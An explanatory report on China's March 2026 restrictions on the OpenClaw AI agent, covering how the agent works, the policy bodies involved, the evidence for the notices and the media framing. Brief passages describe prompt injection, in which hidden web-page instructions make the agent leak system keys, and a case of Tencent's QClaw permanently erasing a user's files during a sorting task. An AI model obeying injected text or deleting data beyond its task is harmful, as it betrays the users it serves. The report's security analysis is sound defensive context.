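# China's OpenClaw restrictions as a test of Beijing's balance between promoting and controlling AI

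## What is OpenClaw, and who makes AI policy in China?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out actions on a computer. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it, and users in China nicknamed it the "lobster". In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises told employees not to install it on office devices, or to seek approval first. The same week, city districts offered subsidies for building on it, and Chinese technology companies released their own versions. Journalists described the episode as a test of whether Xi Jinping's government can promote AI innovation and protect data security at the same time. Assessing that description requires some knowledge of the software and of China's system of government, in which about a dozen bodies help make AI policy.

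### One request, step by step

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, so its bad advice does harm only if a person acts on it. An agent combines the same kind of language model with tools, which are functions the model can call to read a file, run a command or open a web page. *Tools and plugins*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, says that the agent uses tools for everything it does beyond generating text.

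Suppose an office worker sends the message "sort the files in my project folder and email a summary to my manager".

The message starts in an ordinary chat app and travels to the gateway, a program that runs all the time on the user's own computer or on a rented server. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* explains that this one program holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and other apps. Chinese developers have since adapted the software to domestic messaging apps. The gateway therefore needs a login to a chat account and a rule about whose messages to accept. Under the default in OpenClaw's security guide, a stranger who writes to the agent receives a short code, and the gateway ignores the message until the owner approves the sender.

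OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the next stage as "context assembly". The model receives only what each request contains, so the gateway combines standing instructions, the conversation so far, notes from memory, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. To do this, it needs to read the agent's own folder on the disk.

OpenClaw then sends the package over the internet to a model provider, according to a tutorial from the programming-education site freeCodeCamp. OpenClaw has no language model of its own, so the user chooses one, such as Anthropic's Claude, an OpenAI model or the Chinese DeepSeek, and normally supplies a key to an account with that company. Unless the user runs a model on local hardware, the text that the agent has gathered for the task leaves the office at this step and goes to the provider's servers, which may be in another country.

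The model replies with plain text or a request for a tool. For the sorting job, the first request would probably be a command that lists the folder's contents. The gateway runs the command, adds the result to the package and sends everything back to the model, which may then request to open a few files, create subfolders, and so on until the job is done. These steps need permission to read files, change files and run commands. In a standard single-user setup, OpenClaw runs commands without asking the user to confirm them, and a sandbox (a sealed-off area where a command can do little damage) is optional. The developers call this default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). They have a point, since an assistant that needed approval for each of forty file moves would save little time. But mistaken commands, and commands planted by an outsider, also run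 without confirmation.

To send the email, the agent needs access to the mailbox, perhaps through a browser that is already logged in or a mail program that it can operate by command. If it lacks a procedure for this, the user can install a skill, an add-on that gives OpenClaw a new ability. Users usually download skills from a public marketplace such as ClawHub. According to OpenClaw's overview of tools, a skill is mainly a file of written instructions that the gateway loads into the model's prompt. New tools come from plugins, which contain code. A skill for email would describe which commands to run and in what order, and it would work with whatever permissions the agent already had.

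Finally, the gateway posts a reply in the chat and saves a record. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, its memory consists of plain text files, with one for lasting facts and preferences (such as the manager's address) and a set of dated daily notes. Full transcripts also stay on the disk, where any other program with access to the user's files can read them.

Plenty of ordinary programs hold one or two of these permissions. A mail program reads the mailbox and a backup tool reads the files. OpenClaw can hold all of them together, and it takes its orders in everyday language, some of which may come from a web page or document that it was only supposed to read. (The documentation follows the current software, so some details may have been different in March 2026.)

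### From Warelay to OpenAI

Steinberger published the first version on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a play on Claude. Anthropic complained about the trademark, so Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January. Three days later he changed the name to OpenClaw because he didn't like how Moltbot sounded. By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like.

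In mid-February, a few weeks before the Chinese restrictions, Steinberger announced on his personal blog, steipete, that he was joining the American company OpenAI. OpenClaw would pass to a foundation and "stay open and independent". *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would continue to support it. Steinberger wrote that his next goal was an agent "even my mum can use", and conceded that this would take much more thought about safety. The open licence matters most for what followed in China, because it let anyone copy and alter the code. Chinese companies could build on OpenClaw without permission, even if a ministry kept the program off its own computers.

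### Who does what

The Communist Party sets the direction of policy in China, and the State Council, the cabinet led by the premier, turns it into programmes and regulations. Bodies under the State Council do most of the work on AI, and their duties overlap.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet and AI services. It writes most of the binding AI rules and keeps the register in which companies must file their algorithms. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, manages growth targets and large programmes. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the technology industry and also runs NVDB, a national database of software vulnerabilities, two roles that can conflict. China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, issues public security alerts. The Ministry of Public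 Security runs the police and investigates cybercrime, while the Ministry of State Security handles espionage and counter-espionage. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as owner of the largest state firms and can instruct them much as a parent company would.

These bodies don't divide neatly into promoters and controllers. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a plan for spreading AI through factories, carries the names of eight bodies, including the CAC, the NDRC and SASAC. The CAC appears under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, because the state regulator and the Party office are one organisation with two titles. This dual status gives it more weight than an ordinary agency.

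Provinces, cities and city districts rank below the central government. A district government cannot write national rules, but it has a budget, office space and a strong interest in attracting companies. It can offer founders cash or cheap computing power to settle there.

### From notice to law

Chinese authorities publish a great many documents on AI, and foreign coverage often calls all of them "rules". Their legal force varies a lot.

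| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory notice | An agency or a technical body such as CNCERT | Warns and recommends; creates no duty for the public | Security alerts about a piece of software |
| Policy opinion | The State Council or ministries | Gives goals and tasks to officials; cannot create penalties | The AI Plus opinions of 2025 |
| Ministerial measures | The CAC, MIIT and other ministries, often jointly | Bind companies and people; can add only warnings, public criticism and limited fines | The generative AI measures of 2023 |
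| State Council regulation | The State Council | Binds everyone; can add heavier penalties, such as loss of a licence | The network data regulations in force since January 2025 |
| National law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Outranks all of the above | The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 |

A document's legal rank is a poor guide to its practical effect, though. A policy opinion does not bind companies, but officials answer to their superiors for carrying it out and may try to go further than it requires. An internal instruction to government offices or state firms falls outside the legal hierarchy. It works as an order from a superior to a subordinate, and it can be strict without being public.

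Before 2026, nearly all of China's AI-specific rules were ministerial measures, and each covered a particular technology. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They required companies with influence over public opinion to file their algorithms with the CAC and gave users the right to switch off personalised suggestions. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar media, followed in January 2023. The interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release, and made providers responsible for the content their public services produce. Since September 2025, further measures have required labels on AI-generated content, both visible to the user and embedded in the file's data.

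China had no comprehensive AI law when OpenClaw arrived. General laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information partly filled the gap, and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added a short article on AI. The existing measures fitted an agent like OpenClaw poorly. Their drafters had in mind companies that offer a service to the public and are responsible for what it generates. Someone who downloads free code and runs it on an office laptop is not clearly a provider, and what the program does on the machine is a bigger concern than what it writes. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the first policy document specifically on agents, the Implementation Opinions, in May 2026.

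### AI Plus and the 70 percent target

The largest effort to promote AI is AI Plus, a programme launched in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, public services and government (State Council, 2025). It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants agents used in software, finance, law, transport and trade, and in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It also calls for "Agent as a Service" businesses, tolerance of failed experiments, and an open-source community with international links. A popular open-source agent like OpenClaw was close to what the programme, as written, was meant to encourage.

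Its best-known target is over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030, but accounts differ on what the percentage measures. In the English translation of the State Council text, it is the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents, and China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) uses nearly the same wording. The technology newsletter OODA Loop shortened the description to "intelligent applications". The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), describes it roughly as "the adoption rate of applications such as new-generation smart terminals and agents". The closest English wording is from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

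Elsewhere in the document, the State Council counts connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables as smart terminals. It is also unclear from the target sentence whether the 70 percent refers to people, households, firms or devices. Counted broadly, China could reach the target with very few people running anything like OpenClaw, so it is safer to read the figure as a signal of ambition than as a quota for agents.

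Local officials acted on this signal. In December 2025, Chongqing, a south-western municipality with the rank of a province, adopted its own programme, the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025). It repeats the national phrase about terminals and agents but brings the 70 percent target forward to 2026 and sets a target of over 80 percent for 2027.

AI Plus also calls for caution. The State Council ends its list of guiding principles with "security and controllability", and it asks for better AI laws and a better system of security assessment and filing. Geopolitechs' commentary *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* also highlights the call for tiered governance, meaning stricter treatment where risks are greater. The policy's wording is more careful on government offices, where the March 2026 restrictions would apply, than on business. It says AI should enter government affairs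 "in a safe, steady, and orderly fashion".

Officials' standard phrase for this pairing is "coordinating development and security" (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*). Xi set out the idea in 2014, when he told the new National Security Commission that development is the foundation of security and security is the condition for development. The 2021 five-year plan has a part devoted to it, and the phrase now appears in policies on subjects as varied as grain and finance. AI documents often mention both goals in the same sentence. The manufacturing plan, in the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, promises a world-leading open-source ecosystem and, directly afterwards, stronger safety and security governance.

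The second half of the phrase, *anquan*, is broader than its usual translation. According to a translator's note to the State Council text, it covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. An agent that deletes the wrong folder is an *anquan* problem, and so is one that a thief has tricked into sending out passwords. The phrase doesn't specify what to do when development and *anquan* conflict, so each agency has to strike the balance in its own documents.

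## What did the state-sector notices forbid, and how well is this known?

Most of what is known about the March restrictions comes from one Bloomberg article, published on 11 March 2026. It reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices "in recent days" warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) is an updated version of the article, and ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) reprints it at length.

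Bloomberg's sources described several instructions. Some sources said that a number of organisations had to tell their superiors about any copies already installed, so that someone could check the machines and possibly remove the software. This order makes sense only if officials suspected that employees were already running OpenClaw at work. It also left open the possibility that a copy might pass the check and stay installed.

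The notices barred certain employees, including some at state-run banks and government agencies, from installing OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. A phone on an office network, and an agent running on it, can often reach internal systems that are closed to outsiders. As Bloomberg described the rule, it did not cover the same phone on a home connection. One person said that the ban also covered the families of military personnel. That would extend it well beyond the workplace, since many of those relatives presumably don't work for the state.

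Other notices stopped short of a ban and required only prior approval.

It is unclear which software the notices covered. Bloomberg wrote of "OpenClaw AI apps" and "related apps", and in the same article used "OpenClaw apps" for products from Tencent and JD.com. If the notices used the term as loosely, a bank clerk could not install Tencent's version either, and the worry was about agents in general. If they meant only Steinberger's program, a Chinese substitute may have been acceptable. At least one state university offers one. Southwestern University of Finance and Economics' undated manual, *NuwaClaw 安装手册*, tells users how to install a product "like OpenClaw" that runs with a local sandbox and connects to the university's own server.

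Within hours, Tencent's shares gave up much of their gain for the day, and MiniMax, an AI company that had launched its own OpenClaw-based agent in late February, lost all of its gain and traded more than 1% lower. These were prices during trading, not at the close. MiniMax had risen nearly 640% since its listing two months earlier, and a share that volatile can easily fall 1% on an ordinary day. The Taipei Times (2026) version of the story, published on 12 March, said more broadly that Chinese AI and technology stocks "slid after the news".

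### Needing permission

Unlike a ban, an approval rule lets a superior or an IT department decide case by case. They can refuse a clerk with access to customer accounts and approve a developer with a spare laptop and no sensitive files. AcademicJobs' *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent* describes such a rule at Wuhan University of Science and Technology. The university barred private installations on campus devices but let researchers apply for permission, on condition that they ran the agent in a sandbox with minimal permissions, used only approved plugins and kept full logs.

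The two rules may have much the same effect in practice. A manager who approves OpenClaw will take the blame if data leaks and get little credit if the filing goes faster, so many requests would probably fail, and many employees wouldn't bother to ask. Still, an approval rule gives an office a legitimate way to run the software. A government that wanted agents out of its offices altogether would not need an approval procedure, so the difference matters for judging Beijing's intentions. Some officials were plainly still keen. Shenzhen's Futian district had just launched a localised version of OpenClaw for government work, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

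### How good is the evidence?

Reuters published two reports on the notices, and the first has had more influence than it deserves. Parashuraman (2026), in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, relayed Bloomberg's story in a few lines and added that Reuters "could not immediately verify" it. In a fuller report, also dated 11 March, Reuters cited two of its own sources. One said that regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other, who worked at a government agency, said that there was no outright ban there, but that staff had been warned about the risks and advised not to install the software. Reuters could not establish how widespread the ban was.

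The second report corroborates the first. The two accounts differ on how strict the rule was, but Bloomberg had already reported that the notices varied. The main reservation is that neither news agency named its sources, so the same person may have spoken to both.

| Claim | Who supports it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies and state firms discouraged staff from installing OpenClaw on office devices | Several Bloomberg sources and both Reuters sources | Firm |
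| Some staff faced an outright ban | Some Bloomberg sources and one Reuters source | Fairly firm |
| The rules reached some personal devices | Some Bloomberg sources and one Reuters source | Fairly firm |
| Other workplaces required approval or only gave advice | Bloomberg on approval, one Reuters source on advice | Fairly firm |
| Staff had to report copies already installed | Some Bloomberg sources | Plausible, but from one news agency |
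| The ban covered military families | One Bloomberg source | Weak |
| Regulators gave the order | One Reuters source, on state firms only | Weak |

Employees who pass internal instructions to foreign reporters take a serious risk in China, and Reuters noted that neither of its sources had authority to speak to the media. Their anonymity is therefore little reason to doubt them, but it prevents others from checking how many sources there were, where they worked, and whether they had read a notice or only heard about one. In ThePrint's version of the Bloomberg report, the sources wanted to stay anonymous to discuss "a private announcement". The Taipei Times version says "private memos" instead, which is slight evidence that there were several written documents. No such document has become public.

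The biggest gap in what is known is who wrote the notices. Bloomberg referred only to "Chinese authorities", and MIIT and SASAC did not immediately reply to its questions. Several authorities probably sent notices, each to the organisations below it. SASAC would be the obvious author of a notice to an oil company or a telecoms operator, because it owns the largest state firms, but it does not own the largest state banks, and neither it nor MIIT commands the army. Alternatively, one instruction may have come from higher up and each organisation may have turned it into house rules, which would look the same to an employee.

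### Confirmation inside China

Chinese media reported officials' concerns about OpenClaw in detail, but mostly by covering public warnings. On the evening of 11 March, *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026), from Caixin, a leading Chinese business news outlet, led with local incentives for OpenClaw projects and the public alert CNCERT had issued the day before.

The closest thing to on-the-record confirmation of the notices to banks is a warning from the National Internet Finance Association of China, issued in the same week as Bloomberg's story. Caixin's *China Internet Finance Body Raises Alarm Over OpenClaw AI* (2026) reported that the association had warned consumers and financial institutions against using the agent, citing security holes and fraud. MIIT also publicly advised against running unapproved agents on internal networks. Both make the reported notices more believable, because they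 gave banks and other organisations a similar message in public. But neither is one of the notices, and no bank appears to have published its own.

Universities were more open. Most Chinese universities are state institutions, so their rules give some idea of how public bodies handled the software that month. AcademicJobs lists notices from more than a dozen of them between 9 and 12 March. The list needs some care, because AcademicJobs is a recruitment site, gets OpenClaw's launch date wrong, and overstates its own examples in a headline about "urgent bans". Of the examples it details, only Zhuhai College of Science and Technology imposed a total ban, with immediate removal and scans for violations. Central China Normal University kept the software off office servers, and Jiangsu Normal University allowed it on isolated virtual machines or in the cloud. NTD's *China's OpenClaw AI Boom Turns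 Into a Security Crackdown* (2026) adds that Nanjing Institute of Technology ordered staff and students to uninstall it from campus systems, though NTD is a broadcaster with ties to the Falun Gong movement and strongly hostile to the Chinese government.

Two documents from universities' own websites are milder. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* lists eight risks, from hidden instructions in web pages to unexpectedly large bills, but only recommends against installing OpenClaw on a person's main work device. (Jian Qiao is private, so it may not have been on any official mailing list.) University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* is a checklist for people who already run the program. It tells them to close an exposed network port, set a login token of at least 32 random characters and keep passwords, bank details and classified research data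 away from the agent, but it does not tell them to remove it. Peking University was more open to OpenClaw, and its information office's March bulletin records a lecture on the program and a session for sharing experience of using it.

The earliest notices on the AcademicJobs list date from 9 March, two days before Bloomberg's story, so the universities that issued them were not reacting to foreign press coverage. The notices are consistent with many public institutions hearing the same warning and writing rules that varied widely in strictness.

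Hong Kong, which has its own government and civil service, has publicly confirmed its own restriction. On 16 March its technology secretary, Sun Dong, told reporters that all government units had been instructed not to install OpenClaw, according to RTHK's *IT chief urges caution over OpenClaw security risks* (2026). He gave the reasons (excessive permissions, data leaks and system intrusion) and identified the office responsible. No mainland official is known to have confirmed the mainland notices in the same detail.

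### How "warned" became "banned"

The confusion over wording began in Bloomberg's article, which used several terms for the restrictions. The headline said that China "moves to curb" OpenClaw, and the opening sentence said that authorities "moved to restrict" it. Further down, the article said that notices were "warning" organisations against it, that certain employees were "banned" from installing it, and that other notices stopped short of a ban. Each term was accurate for some of those affected, but later writers picked just one.

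ThePrint's own summary, above the reprinted text, said that employees "are banned" from installing OpenClaw on office computers and personal phones, leaving out the word "certain" and the condition about the company's network. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* used "bans" in the headline but "warned" in its first sentence. *AI bot hype in China*, from the German technology site heise online, combined Bloomberg's report with CNCERT's public alert and said that CNCERT had advised authorities, state firms and banks to keep OpenClaw off work devices. A reader of that article would wrongly conclude that the instruction to the state sector had a known author and a published text.

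Later that month, The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026) stated, without the earlier qualifications or a source, that regulators "have already banned" the software for everyone who works at a state firm or a government agency. One of the people who spoke to Reuters would support this for state firms, but the person at the government agency flatly contradicts it, and so do the notices that asked only for approval.

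In fairness to The Wire China, a warning can be hard to distinguish from a ban inside a bureaucracy. The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026) quotes Sun Dong as saying that his bureau had "reminded" departments "at the present stage" not to install the software on computers linked to the government network. The Standard's *Financial chief calls for improvements to OpenClaw amid cybersecurity concerns* reported that departments were "barred". That word is defensible, because a civil servant would be unwise to treat such a reminder as optional. "Banned" is more misleading for the mainland notices, because it hides the fact that some workplaces could still approve the software's use.

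The most the evidence supports is that, in the days before 11 March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received or issued instructions against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some were bans, others required approval or gave advice, and the share of each is unknown. "Restricted" is the best single word for this. It is wrong to say that China banned OpenClaw, because none of the reported notices applied to private companies or the general public.

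### Since March

Nobody appears to have reported that the authorities lifted, extended or replaced the restrictions. Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (China Daily, 2026) reports that CNCERT and an industry association issued safety guidelines on 22 March for individuals, enterprises, cloud providers and developers. The advice to enterprises implies that many of them will keep running OpenClaw, but such public guidance does not cancel an internal order. Two months later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026) still described OpenClaw as banned for state-owned enterprises and in several schools, and mentioned no change. This is weak evidence that the notices remain in force, because an agency or a bank could drop an unpublished rule without telling anyone outside.

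## What did the March 2026 coverage say was being tested?

Two articles did the most to present the OpenClaw episode as a test. Bloomberg published the first on 13 March 2026, two days after its report on the state-sector notices, and The Star reprinted it in full as *China’s OpenClaw frenzy tests Xi’s approach to regulate AI*. The Wire China published the second on 29 March. Their headlines are very similar, but their arguments differ, and most of the experts quoted made narrower points than the headlines suggest.

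### Bloomberg: ambition against control

Bloomberg began with China's ambition to lead the world in AI and spread it through the economy, citing an official target to grow the core digital industries from 10.5% of GDP in 2025 to 12.5% by 2030. OpenClaw's rapid adoption seemed to fulfil this ambition. Tencent, Alibaba, MiniMax and Baidu launched compatible tools, local governments offered subsidies, and hundreds of people queued outside a shop in Shenzhen for help installing the software.

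But OpenClaw needs wide access to private data, can communicate with the outside world and comes from abroad. Beijing had already warned that foreign actors were seeking Chinese geospatial and genetic data, so the authorities warned state firms and agencies not to install OpenClaw. Bloomberg concluded that the ambition was "jutting up against the ruling Communist Party's instinct for stability and control".

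That last step is the weakest. A warning to state offices conflicts with the ambition only if it hinders it, and Bloomberg gave no example of a project that the notices had held back. The "instinct" is also Bloomberg's own explanation. Neither of the policy experts it quoted mentioned it, and both talked about speed instead. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, said that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies "with extraordinary speed", but that people were adopting OpenClaw and similar tools even faster. Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that a regulation could be out of date "before the ink is dry".

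Sheehan said all governments face this same challenge, which rather weakens the idea that it tests Xi in particular. If every government is too slow for this technology, China's slowness is little evidence of the Party's attitude to control.

Bloomberg also reported that China had no regulation yet on who is responsible for an agent's actions. But on 11 March the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, announced that it would begin trials of agents' trustworthiness late that month and develop standards for their use.

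### The Wire China: growth against protection

The Wire China described a different conflict, in which Beijing wants the economic benefits of agents but also has to protect their users, some of whom were complaining. One Shanghai consultant asked QClaw, Tencent's tool for running OpenClaw through WeChat, to sort files into two folders, and it permanently erased dozens of documents. The article's standfirst said a backlash from such "lobster victims" pushed regulators to act, whereas Bloomberg attributed their action to the runaway uptake of foreign software.

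Both explanations may be right, but for different measures. Consumer complaints are a plausible explanation for the public safety guidelines of 22 March, but a poor one for the state-sector notices, because those protected offices and had gone out before 11 March.

On the benefits, The Wire China quoted Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tse said China's core strategy is "diffusion of AI models and applications" through ordinary industries, from finance to manufacturing. That goal makes the notices matter more than the goal of world leadership, which Bloomberg described. A country can build excellent models even if its banks avoid agents, but it can't claim to have spread agents through the economy if its largest state firms don't use them.

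Tiezhen Wang, who heads the Asia-Pacific work of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that compliance takes up developers' time and may slow them down, but also that regulation always lags behind technology and "may never be enough". If Wang is right on both points, Beijing cannot balance promoting and controlling AI perfectly, because any rule will burden developers and still be late.

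Kristy Loke, a fellow at MATS Research who studies China's AI governance, gave the clearest description of OpenClaw as a test. Loke said that since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Chinese regulators have discussed how to balance regulation with staying competitive, and that OpenClaw was "very much a test case of how well that works". This is a more modest claim than Bloomberg's, because Loke treats the balance as a policy problem that officials have been working on for years and OpenClaw as a new and difficult example of it.

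### The worry about jobs

Bloomberg added that "lobster fever" could threaten social stability by replacing workers in a fragile labour market, where youth unemployment had been above 15% for the previous six months. Victor Chen, a fintech worker in Guangzhou who used OpenClaw to develop games and write novels, told Bloomberg that governments everywhere were unprepared for mass unemployment caused by AI. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, was more positive in The Wire China. He said a colleague had built four agents to run a synthetic influencer, and called them "four virtual employees".

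The unemployment figure is correct but is poor evidence about AI. Caixin Global's *China's Youth Unemployment Rises After Six-Month Decline* (2026) reports that the rate for 16- to 24-year-olds, excluding students, fell for six months to 16.1% in February, then rose to 16.9% in March. Cheng's *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026) reports that it reached 18.9% in August, equalling the highest level under the current method of counting. The statistics bureau attributed that month's rise in overall unemployment mainly to new graduates looking for work. By October the youth rate was 17.2%, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). Because the rate moves with the academic calendar, it can't demonstrate an effect of AI, though it may conceal one.

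Bloomberg also cited a Peking University study of more than a million job postings, which found that recruitment was already falling in the fields most exposed to AI, including accounting, editing and programming. The economist Zhang Dandan and colleagues probably wrote the study, since their list of highly exposed jobs in Peking University's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?* (2025) is almost the same.

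Peking University and Zhaopin's *中国“人工智能-大语言模型技术”暴露指数* (2025) uses about 200,000 job advertisements a year from Zhaopin's recruitment site, covering 2018 to July 2025. A language model picked out the tasks in each advertisement, and software matched them to the 19,265 tasks in O*NET, an American database of occupations. A model also scored every O*NET task, mainly by whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality. A job's exposure is the weighted average of its tasks' scores.

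So exposure measures what AI could do, even though employers may not have acted on it. The team also warned that online advertisements over-represent cities, young and educated people, and better-paid work, which is a serious gap if the worry is unrest across the whole workforce.

The link to hiring is suggestive. *Large language models affecting jobs* (Li, 2025) describes an earlier report by the same university and Zhaopin, which found that postings fell more in the more exposed occupations between 2022 and 2024. Sales and business development's share of all postings fell by over five percentage points. But industrial restructuring may have contributed, according to the report, and even the newer advertisements end four months before the first version of OpenClaw appeared, so they can show at most an effect of chatbots.

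In June, Caixin Global's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) made the worry more specific. It reported Zhang's view that companies were hiring less rather than dismissing staff, and that overall unemployment remained stable. Reduced hiring would hurt graduates first. A ShanghaiTech University team was more optimistic. According to Yicai Global's *AI Restructures China’s Labor Market, but Job Disappearance Is False Proposition*, the team found that AI could take over much of the work in over a quarter of newly advertised jobs, but that these jobs are not necessarily at high risk where human skills complement the software.

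In March, Bloomberg reported that the human resources ministry was drafting guidance on AI and jobs, with no release date. National guidelines came out on 23 October. They set 18 tasks in six areas, including a mechanism for assessing the risks of AI adoption to employment, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that the guidelines favour AI where workers are scarce or conditions dangerous, and call for careful management of its "scope, pace, and intensity" in labour-intensive industries. Bloomberg was right that jobs would become a reason for caution. But the jobs question concerns AI in general and will take years to resolve, so what happens to one program on office computers can't settle it.

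### Five questions in one word

Some writers used "test" in another sense, to mean a trial of the software. In April a Bloomberg Opinion column, reprinted in the Taipei Times, described the value of letting millions of users "stress-test a new class of software", and the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East headline *OpenClaw Frenzy Turns China Into Agentic AI’s Biggest Test Bed* expresses the same idea.

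Where the government is on trial, the word covers at least five questions, and China could pass on some and fail on others. Neither Bloomberg nor The Wire China set a pass mark. Reasonable ones would be:

| Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Do regulators act fast enough? | Usable rules on agents take effect before a serious, foreseeable incident | A major leak or loss of a kind that officials had warned about comes first, or the rules arrive when people have moved on to other software |
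| Do the centre and the localities pull the same way? | Local programmes adopt the security conditions that central agencies recommend, and Beijing leaves the programmes alone | Beijing orders a city to withdraw its support, or a district pays for installations that a central notice forbids |
| Do security measures choke adoption? | Use of agents keeps growing outside the restricted offices | Use falls, and companies or users blame the rules |
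| Do warnings become workable rules? | A binding text settles who answers for an agent's actions, and ordinary firms manage to comply | After a year there are still only alerts and notices, or firms withdraw useful products because they cannot comply |
| Can China adopt a foreign tool without depending on it? | Chinese versions keep working, with domestic models and security fixes, if the original project closes or changes its terms | Users lose an important function when a foreign company withdraws a model, a marketplace or an update |

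Schaefer compared regulators' speed with the rate of adoption. Nearly every government would fail that test, because free software can gain users in weeks and hardly any government can write a rule that quickly. It is fairer to judge regulators by harm. Sheehan's point about outdated rules needs a separate criterion, as later events show. In September, *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that the craze had faded and that the United States now had more copies of OpenClaw running than China. A rule written for OpenClaw alone would have become outdated, as Sheehan predicted, while one written for agents in general might still be useful.

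No expert in either article said that central and local government were in conflict. Bloomberg only mentioned the subsidies in Shenzhen, Wuxi and Hefei alongside the notices. The Taipei Times column contrasted Beijing's calls for caution with local governments' competition for developers. But a city can pay a private start-up to build on OpenClaw while a state bank keeps it off its computers, so the appearance of both policies in the same week is not by itself a failure.

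Whether security measures stifle adoption is closest to what Loke and Wang had in mind, and it is the hardest of the five to measure. The Wire China cited China's daily token use, which rose from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion in March. That figure covers every kind of AI, and agents use many tokens per task, so it can grow without any new users. The Wire China took the AI Plus target to mean the share of enterprises using agents, but the target's wording is too vague to judge whether it has been met.

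A fall in OpenClaw's use would not be enough to show that Beijing had failed the test. Capelouto attributed the decline largely to the difficulty of using OpenClaw and the cost of tokens. Some companies were also cautious for their own reasons. Yin Tongyue, chairman of the carmaker Chery, told Bloomberg that he had asked staff to wait for a training programme before installing it. By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations quotes Steinberger as saying that employees at many Chinese companies might lose their jobs for not using OpenClaw.

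Regulation is easier to blame in a case from July. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were withdrawing user-created agents before rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July. Those agents were conversational companions, so the case does not count against the OpenClaw restrictions, but it shows the kind of evidence needed to conclude that Beijing had failed the test.

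A year is a fair deadline for moving from warnings to rules, because the generative AI measures took effect about nine months after ChatGPT's release. Domino Theory's *OpenClaw and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* describes a central government that avoids regulating too early, then hardens its policy in stages, with increasing legal authority. If that is right, an alert with no legal force was a normal first stage.

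The Wire China reported in March that officials were drafting standards for agents and might introduce IDs that trace an agent to its owner. The Implementation Opinions came out in May, and on 26 June *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported a national standard with a unified identity system. An ID helps to find an agent's owner after an accident, but it does not determine whether the owner, the developer or the model company pays.

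The coverage paid least attention to China's dependence on foreign technology. Bloomberg called OpenClaw "foreign technology" but quoted nobody on whether that mattered. The open licence protects Chinese companies if Steinberger's project closes, but they are more exposed if they rely on its security fixes, skills from ClawHub or an American model. The uncertainty over whether the notices covered Chinese versions also matters here, because a domestic substitute could address concerns about the software's origin but not about what agents can do.

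## Which security risks were regulators responding to?

The state-sector notices are unpublished, so the best evidence of officials' concerns is their public statements. Between early February and late March 2026, Chinese agencies and official associations issued at least eight warnings or sets of guidelines on OpenClaw. Most of the dangers they described would apply to organisations in any country.

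### Four ways to get hurt

CNCERT, the national emergency response team, gave the standard list of risks on 10 March (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*). The first was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them when it reads the page during an ordinary task. In CNCERT's example, this leaks the user's system keys.

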